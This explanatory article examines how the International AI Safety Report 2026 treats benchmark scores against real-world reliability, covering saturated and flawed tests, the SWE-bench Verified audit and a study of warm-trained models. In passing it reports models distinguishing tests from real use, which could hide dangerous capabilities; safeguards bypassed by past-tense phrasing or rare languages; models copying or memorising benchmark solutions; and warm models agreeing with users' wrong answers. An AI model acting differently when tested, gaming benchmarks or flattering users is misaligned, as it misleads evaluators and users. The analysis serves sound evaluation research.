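# How the International AI Safety Report weighs benchmark gains against real-world reliability

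## What the Report is and what it says about progress and reliability

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT and Claude that can perform many different tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how developers and governments can manage those risks.

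The International AI Safety Report finds that AI systems score ever higher on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. But the same systems make elementary mistakes and often fail at long tasks, and researchers have found it hard to measure the gains they bring at work.

### Mandate, writers and review

The governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 mandated the Report. An interim report followed in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a few weeks before an AI summit in India.

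A team of more than 30 people writes the Report under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, representatives of industry and civil society, and a group of senior researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) choose the panel's members, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website. For the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed 30 countries, including the United States, which is not on the 2026 list.

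The panel gives only technical feedback. The companies that comment on the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the content. Many sections end by listing difficulties that policymakers face, but the Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

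The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it drops topics the first edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. It also uses only evidence published before December 2025. The newest language models it lists as examples are from the generation of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the studies it cites examine even older tools. For instance, a trial of experienced programmers that the Report cites several times measured the effect of AI tools from early 2025.

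### The terms

Much of the Report's case depends on a few terms, and the writers define some of them more firmly than others.

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. According to the glossary, designers often intend a benchmark's tasks to represent real-world use. The word "often" was not in the definition that the same project published four months earlier, in which every benchmark served both to represent real-world use and to quantify bad behaviour.

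An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human oversight. It can use tools, create files, act on websites or delegate part of the job to another agent. A system that looks up an address and sends an email is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that drafts the email for someone to check is not.

The International AI Safety Report defines reliability in two ways. In §2.2.1, it is the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. The glossary also requires consistency, but only under the conditions for which the developers designed the system. If an agent fails on a website unlike anything in its training data, it is unreliable by the definition in §2.2.1, because its user did not intend the failure. By the glossary's definition, the developer could reply that the website was outside the design conditions. Bengio and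 colleagues list failures on unfamiliar inputs among the reliability problems, so they seem to need the broader definition in §2.2.1.

The glossary has no entry for "jagged" or "evaluation gap", although both terms are central to the Report. An AI system has jagged capabilities when it succeeds at some hard tasks and fails at some easier ones. The evaluation gap is a shortcoming of tests, which the Report defines in its executive summary as the failure of pre-deployment test results to predict usefulness or risk in the real world. At the start of Chapter 1, the Report goes further and states that such results often seem to overstate practical utility.

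Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. For dangerous capabilities, the International AI Safety Report warns about tests that understate them. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could allow a dangerous capability to go unnoticed until after release.

The last term, the evidence dilemma, refers to policymakers having to make decisions about a new technology before strong evidence about it exists. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but serious harm may occur if they wait. The dilemma is acute for general-purpose AI because capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect.

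### Where the two halves of the finding appear

Bengio and colleagues discuss both progress and reliability in §1.2, on current capabilities. They report that leading models score over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations and over 80% on graduate-level science questions, and that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also describe systems that invent citations, miscount the objects in a picture and abandon a task because of a pop-up advertisement. They summarise the section in a table, paraphrased below, of what "most experts agree" general-purpose AI could and could not do.

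| Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently in many languages | Perform equally well in languages with far less online text than English |
| Write and debug code for narrow, clearly specified tasks | Carry out projects of several days independently |
| Solve exam-style mathematics and science problems at graduate level | Solve mathematics and science problems that need new insight or long chains of combined reasoning |
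| Help with research, for example by reviewing literature or analysing data | Write text with a very high assurance that it contains no false statements |
| Make highly realistic images and short videos | Do useful physical work through robots, such as housework |

The original does not pair the rows, but pairing them shows how carefully the writers hedged the left-hand column, which limits the code to narrow tasks and the mathematics to well-posed problems. In the right-hand column, only some of the entries name tasks that systems could not do at all. The entry on false statements concerns how often systems err, and the entry on languages concerns a difference in quality. The table has no references, and the section contains no survey of experts to support the phrase "most experts agree", so the table is best read as the judgement of the writers and their reviewers about the systems of late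 2025. The entry on mathematics that needs new insight no longer holds in December 2026.

In §1.3, on capabilities by 2030, the International AI Safety Report notes that the length of software task that agents complete with an 80% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, agents could handle tasks of several days by the end of the decade. The Report adds that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the test tasks don't involve the incomplete information and coordination with others that make real software work messy.

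The Report presents four scenarios from the OECD without committing to a forecast. They range from a standstill in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. In the standstill scenario, AI in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but false statements and a lack of robustness still limit its reliability.

Section 2.2.1 of the Report covers the harm that AI failures can cause, with examples from law, medicine and finance. The Report says that systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and invent facts less often, which is one reason companies now deploy AI much more widely. But systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks, and no combination of known methods makes them reliable enough for critical fields. Agents pose greater risks because a person has fewer chances to step in before a mistake takes effect.

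The International AI Safety Report covers productivity studies in §1.2 and the labour market in §2.3.1. Its executive summary reports no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could affect its work, either by helping with tasks or by taking them over. Economists disagree about how large the later effects will be.

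The Report returns to the evaluation gap in §3.1, which covers the technical and institutional obstacles to managing risk. In Chapter 1 the gap is mainly a reason to doubt that a high-scoring system is useful, but as an obstacle to risk management it is a reason to doubt that a system is safe because its test results are reassuring.

### How the wording changed between editions

The project's first report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already warned of a "significant disparity" between benchmark results and the ability to apply knowledge reliably in practical situations.

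The January 2025 edition listed "reliability issues" among the established harms of general-purpose AI, alongside scams and privacy violations, and already used the term "evidence dilemma". Its key findings did not include the terms "jagged" or "evaluation gap", but a late addition gives an example of the same problem. After the report was written but before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a note about them. The model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Yet there was no public information about how it performed in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks.

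The pace of such results led the team to publish shorter reports between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up. The *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, describes a gap between "benchmark performance and real-world effectiveness" and cites low success rates in simulated workplaces as evidence. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published a month later, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

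The February 2026 edition names the gap and defines it slightly differently. In October, the gap was the difference between high benchmark results and low results on realistic tasks. In the 2026 edition, it is the failure of benchmark results to predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. This claim is broader and more durable, because better agents could close the difference between the two sets of results while people might still be unable to tell from a benchmark score what to expect in practice.

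The headline figure for agents also changed. The First Key Update highlighted coding tasks of over two hours, at which systems succeeded half the time. The list of key developments that opens the 2026 edition gives a figure of about half an hour, for tasks that agents can "reliably" complete. This matches the figure that Bengio and colleagues give elsewhere for an 80% success rate, so the drop reflects a stricter standard rather than worse agents. "Reliably" is still a generous word for failing one time in five, a rate they consider too high for much professional work.

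The February edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, with no Key Update to it so far. A separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel has a wider remit that includes human rights, culture and child safety, but it describes much the same evidence dilemma, in which governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence only after the chance to act has passed.

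### What the asterisk means

In the February 2026 Report, an asterisk beside a numbered reference marks industry-affiliated work. A note at the head of the reference list defines this as work that a for-profit AI company published, or work with more than half of its authors affiliated with such a company. In the First Key Update of October 2025, half was enough for a preprint, a paper circulated before peer review.

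The asterisk is useful because companies supply much of the evidence about their own products. Of the two exam scores in §1.2, the one above 90% comes from a starred OpenAI publication and the one above 80% from a starred Google DeepMind publication. Bengio and colleagues cite three studies to support the claim that programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI, and two of the three are starred. The trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% is unstarred and comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

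Some of the evidence of progress comes from independent researchers. METR is also the source of the seven-month doubling, perhaps the most striking such evidence in the Report. Companies, in turn, contribute to the less flattering findings, and the study showing that accuracy on mathematics problems can fall when someone inserts irrelevant information carries an asterisk. The asterisk reflects who published a work and its authors' affiliations, but not who funded the research, and the note gives no rule for how far to discount a starred source.

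## Benchmark scores and why the Report discounts them

Bengio and colleagues base their claim of rapid progress largely on five tests. On four of them, leading scores have risen again since the Report's evidence cutoff in December 2025. The fifth, MMLU, does not appear in the results tables OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

| Test | What it asks | In the Report | Leading score in 2026 |
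|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions at undergraduate level, from chemistry to law | Over 90% | Absent from OpenAI's tables |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | Over 80% | 96.0% (September) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six problems for the best pre-university students | Five of six (July 2025) | Six of six |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real requests to repair or change Python software | A rising trend to November 2025 | 95.5% (June) |
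| FrontierMath | Unpublished mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level | Under 2% in 2024, about 25% in 2025 | 97.6% on the hardest tier (September) |

The new GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath figures come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The SWE-bench Verified score is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and comes from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about 8% of Olympiad contestants win gold. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores in 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

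The two FrontierMath scores are for different sets of problems, and the real rise is steeper than the one from 25% to 97.6%. The 25% includes undergraduate-level problems, whereas the 97.6% is for Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of that tier's 48 problems, or 13%, in 2025. Some of the later gain may come from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and corrected or removed 19 in Tier 4. But a model could already have scored about 60% on Tier 4 by solving only the sound problems, so the errors cannot explain most of the rise from 13%.

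In mathematics, at least, higher scores have come with useful work. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These results are compatible with the Report's doubts about benchmarks, which concern how much one can infer about a particular use from a score alone.

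### Why a score can rise without a gain in use

A benchmark score goes up when a system gets better at the skill the benchmark tests. It also goes up when the answers were in the training data, when engineers improve the software around the model, or when they let the model compute for longer on each question. Memorised answers don't help with new problems, and the last two gains reach users only if the product they use has similar software and gives the model similar time to compute.

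In §3.1, Bengio and colleagues describe three limitations of current testing. One is that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the skill they were designed to measure. Their example is the multiple-choice format, in which a model can find the right answer through a shortcut, such as ruling out implausible options, without being able to produce the answer itself. Both MMLU and GPQA Diamond use this format.

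FrontierMath isn't multiple choice, but its scoring still depends only on the final answer. The model submits short Python code that returns its answer, and a program checks whether the answer is correct. Epoch AI asks the model to explain its reasoning first, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. A model that computes some cases and guesses the pattern gets the same point as one that could prove the result, even though a mathematician usually needs the proof.

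Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite strong evidence from a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A second study found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from high-scoring models in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. This finding is harder to weigh because Bengio and colleagues do not say how common those answers were.

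In a more recent case, Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond with an optional fallback that sent refused questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the pair scored 93%, but the score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The same change lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index by less than a quarter of a point. A customer who looked only at the overall score would not have known that, without the fallback, the model might refuse many science questions.

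Tests also cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that they could get round this training by putting the request in the past tense. A tester can add past-tense requests to the next test, but users will still find phrasings that nobody thought of. These gaps matter more for safety than for usefulness, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works, while a model that fails on an odd phrasing can still help with most tasks.

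### Saturation, computing power and the test set-up

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. All six models in OpenAI's GPQA Diamond results, from three developers, scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, so the best and worst scores differ by about seven questions. The same models can differ much more on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%.

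Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the classic kind of reasoning benchmark is finished, and that new ones must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives up the last, because nobody had solved any of its 68 problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, as of August 2026. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, scored 3%. Epoch AI has since counted 17 of the problems as solved, with or without the help of AI, so even this test may not last long.

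Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model called s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond when it could compute for longer. They conclude that a model's effective capabilities can improve after training. This makes it hard to give a model a single score. OpenAI's tables, for example, give the best result across effort settings, so a customer who chooses a lower setting may get worse results.

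Repeated attempts have a similar effect. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it raises the score from 13% to 17%. The higher score is a fair measure only if the user can easily check answers, because otherwise the user can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

The software around the model can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a test in which agents must work out how unfamiliar environments operate. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. More computing power can't explain the higher score, since that run cost less. OpenAI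 argues that the second set-up is closer to real use. If so, the standard score understated the performance customers would get.

### What 90% on a programming test counts

In §1.3, Bengio and colleagues note that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark cannot necessarily build functional software applications. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and edits the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the original repair and should now pass, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets the point only if every test passes, so a score of 90% means that it passed every test on 450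 of the 500 issues.

Building an application involves much more than these tasks, in which other people have already decided what the software is for, designed its structure and written nearly all of its code. The changes tend to be small, and in one sample of the tasks the original human repairs averaged about 17 lines. All 12 projects are in Python. No person reads the model's code, so a clumsy repair that passes the tests scores as high as a clean one.

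In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR tested how much this last omission matters. ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from 95 of the tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had accepted all 47. METR therefore expressed the AI results as a percentage of the human result.

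After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not properly fix the issue. If the same proportion held for a model that scored 90%, maintainers would accept its work on about 45% of the issues.

METR does not regard this as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models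 that were state of the art when released.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, allows a rough comparison for newer models because it grades whether a maintainer would accept a change. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to R&D World's table, and 53.5% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, according to OpenAI's table. The stricter grading may not explain the whole difference, because the FrontierCode tasks may also be harder.

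### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, twenty days after the Report came out, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The company had created this version of the test in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and keeping 500. It gave its reasons for stopping in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

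OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In other tasks, the tests covered more than the issue described. One issue described a single problem, but the tests checked for all three that the original repair had fixed. Tests with faults like these mark correct work wrong and make a model look less capable than it is.

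The auditors also found that scores could be too high, because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

These errors in opposite directions do not simply cancel out. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without information about the hidden requirements would be unlikely to score much above 84%. Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves only 22 or 23 failures. Assuming Anthropic ran the tasks unchanged, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the original fixes or correctly guessed what the tests required. The rise from the low 80s to the mid-90s is therefore poor evidence of better programming.

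OpenAI had some interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model too, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its guide, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which now looks too low.

The audit largely justifies the Report's caution. The Report had warned that many common tests were outdated, contaminated by training data or too narrow. Yet it also used SWE-bench Verified to represent programming in its chart of progress, with no warning about the benchmark in the caption. And its criticism of benchmarks mostly concerns inflated scores, whereas many of the faults OpenAI found made scores too low.

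As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. Epoch AI deletes those records before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

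## Simple failures, altered questions and unfamiliar tasks

Even a benchmark without faulty questions produces only an average score, which does not show where a system will fail or how predictably. The Report's main word for this problem is "jagged", which it uses for capabilities that "vary widely among different tasks and contexts". The same paragraph describes systems that respond inconsistently to identical or similar inputs. The Report uses "brittleness" for a loss of accuracy after a small change to a question, and it lists failure on unfamiliar inputs among the reliability problems.

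These problems are separate, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for the others.

| Problem | Evidence that would show it | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven results across tasks | One system's results on several tasks, with human results to show which tasks are easy | Avoid the weak tasks, once they are known |
| Inconsistent results on one task | Results from repeated attempts, or from many equivalent versions of a question | Check every answer that matters |
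| Failure on new kinds of task | Results on tasks unlike the training data that people can solve without preparation | Try the system on the new task before relying on it |

A single score can't distinguish between the first two problems. Suppose two systems both score 80% on a test of 100 questions. One always answers the same 80 questions correctly, while the other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If a tester asks each question five times, the first system gets all five attempts right on 80 questions. The second gets all five right on only about 33, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. A user can learn which questions the first system gets wrong, but has to check everything the second one produces.

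### Gaps in knowledge

As an example of uneven results, the Report notes that AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of questions about everyday life in Ethiopia. The figures come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday knowledge that sources such as Wikipedia seldom record. It covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, with 500 short-answer questions for the United States and 1,000 for Ethiopia in English and Amharic.

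This is good evidence of unevenness, because the US questions are as easy for Americans as the Ethiopian questions are for Ethiopians. The size of the gap is less certain. Both percentages are averages over all the models in the study, so they understate what the best model could do. Even so, GPT-4, the strongest, had a gap of up to 57 percentage points between cultures. The US questions were in English, and Myung and colleagues describe the gap as one between languages as well as cultures. They also found that models did better in English than in the local language when that language had little online text. Some of the 67-point difference may therefore reflect poor Amharic rather than ignorance about Ethiopia, and developers would have to fix these two problems differently.

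Bengio and colleagues also cite an evaluation across 83 languages in which models performed much worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. This unevenness affects safety too, because users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in its training data.

For factual errors, the Report relies on *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short questions that each have one checkable answer. Models must answer without a search engine or other tools, and another AI model grades the answers. The questions are a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 and built from questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers work for Google, so the Report marks the study with an asterisk.

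Bengio and colleagues cite these results as evidence that leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". The score does not show how often this happens, because it combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the score is 2*c*/(1 + *a*). A model that scored 55.6% by attempting every question would be wrong on 44% of them, while a model that got the same score but declined one question in five would be wrong on 30% of all questions. The second model is better for a user who can't check the answers.

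The test also does not measure confidence directly, because it counts any attempted answer, whatever its tone. OpenAI picked the original questions for their difficulty, so the error rate is much higher than a user should expect on ordinary questions, especially in a product that can search the web. The test does show that models often guess when they could admit that they don't know.

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates missing knowledge from failed recall by testing the same fact in several ways. The model may have to complete a sentence quoted from the source, answer a question that reuses some of the source's words, or answer a question phrased as a user would ask it. Other versions offer multiple-choice answers or reverse the question, for example by giving the book and asking for the author instead of the other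 way round. If a model can complete the quoted sentence but fails on the user's phrasing, it has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it.

The paper concludes that recall is the bottleneck. If that is right, many errors on tests like SimpleQA Verified depend on how someone asks the question rather than on gaps in knowledge, so they are harder for a user to anticipate.

### Irrelevant details and altered pictures

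For mathematics, the Report cites *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues at Apple, which tests this kind of sensitivity directly. The paper turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The arithmetic stayed about as difficult, so a system that had mastered the method should have scored the same on every version.

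Many of the more than 20 models scored inconsistently across sets of altered questions, and gaps of up to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst sets were common. But the strongest models lost little on average, with GPT-4o falling only from 95.2% to 94.9%.

The larger drops came from a further test, the one Bengio and colleagues describe, in which the researchers added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The drop in accuracy ranged from 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to 65.7 points for a small Microsoft model.

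Researchers disagree about whether such errors show that models memorise patterns instead of reasoning. Some of the errors may also be reasonable misreadings. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a student might also assume that the small kiwis don't count. Without results from people on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from poor reasoning and how much from such misreadings. The versions with new names and numbers don't have this problem, so they are clearer evidence of inconsistency, but the effect is much smaller in the best models.

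The Report cites two studies for its claim that models struggle with "basic counting of objects in a scene", but the studies measured rather different things. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on maps, mazes and grids. Some otherwise competitive models did worse than random guessing, and models given the picture often did worse than similar models given only a description in words. This is evidence that models are weak at a particular skill, and so that their performance is uneven across tasks.

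Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted correctly only 17% of the time on average, and telling them to double-check improved their accuracy by only about two percentage points. The models had no such trouble with the unaltered pictures.

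The most likely explanation is that the models answered from what they knew about the logo or the animal instead of looking closely. If so, the result shows less about counting in general than the Report's wording suggests. A model might count unfamiliar machine parts quite well and still miss the one product on a production line that differs slightly from the usual design, which for an inspector is a worse failure than miscounting.

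Bengio and colleagues point out that sensitivity to wording also makes it hard to prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability, because a different prompt might elicit it.

These figures describe models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they can't be assumed to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The relatively small drop for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gives some reason to expect newer models to do better. Testing this would require asking each question with and without the change, because scores on the original questions could rise without the gap closing.

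### The experiment with warm models

The Report's strongest example of misleading benchmark scores comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the model and kept the questions the same, unlike the studies above, which changed the questions. The Report's description matches a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

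The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, without changing the facts, and checked a random sample of 50. They then trained five models further on the rewritten conversations. Four were open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o.

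To confirm that the training had worked, Ibrahim and colleagues used a measure based on an older language model, GPT-2. It scores a text as warm if the text is more likely to follow a phrase such as "My friend said" than one such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same 1,625 questions: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. The researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgements.

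The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. Warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In one example from the preprint, a user asked whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat. A warm version of Llama-70B expressed delight at the question and replied that many of them can contain it.

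The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, for example that the user felt sad. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The gap between the warm and original models varied with what the user wrote.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
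| With an emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| With a wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are noticeably lower than the "10–30 percentage points" that Bengio and colleagues report. That range comes from the paper's abstract and presumably describes particular combinations of model, question set and message. An increase of about seven points is a better summary for a plain question. That is still a large effect, since the average relative increase in errors across the four sets was 60%.

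### Why equal scores did not mean equal reliability

The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A customer who looked only at these two scores would have thought the warm and original versions of the other four models equally good.

This is more direct evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, which differ in size, training data and much else. Here each warm model had an almost identical twin, and the researchers ruled out several other explanations for the difference:

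- **Weaker safeguards.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm models wrote 734 characters on average and the originals 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Extra training of any kind.** The researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

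The cold models are the most important comparison because they did not get worse, as they should have if retraining itself had damaged the models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but something about the warm style clearly made the models worse.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the Report's inference that "some harms surface only during deployment". The researchers found these harms before any deployment, with question sets that developers already use widely. MMLU and GSM8K were the wrong tests for this fault, and a developer who also ran the other four sets would have noticed it.

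Format may be part of the reason. MMLU's multiple-choice questions leave a model little room to be agreeable, whereas the four sets that revealed the errors required open answers. Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not yet know which features of a task trigger the trade-off, but their results suggest an easy way to improve testing. Standard question sets include no remarks from sad users and few from users who already believe a wrong answer, so testers could repeat some questions with the kinds of remarks that real users make.

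It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. All five models date from 2024, and large developers may have training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. The preprint argues that makers of companion apps are likely to use simple methods like those in the experiment. It also reports that instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. When the user's message included a wrong answer, errors rose by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

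### Unfamiliar environments

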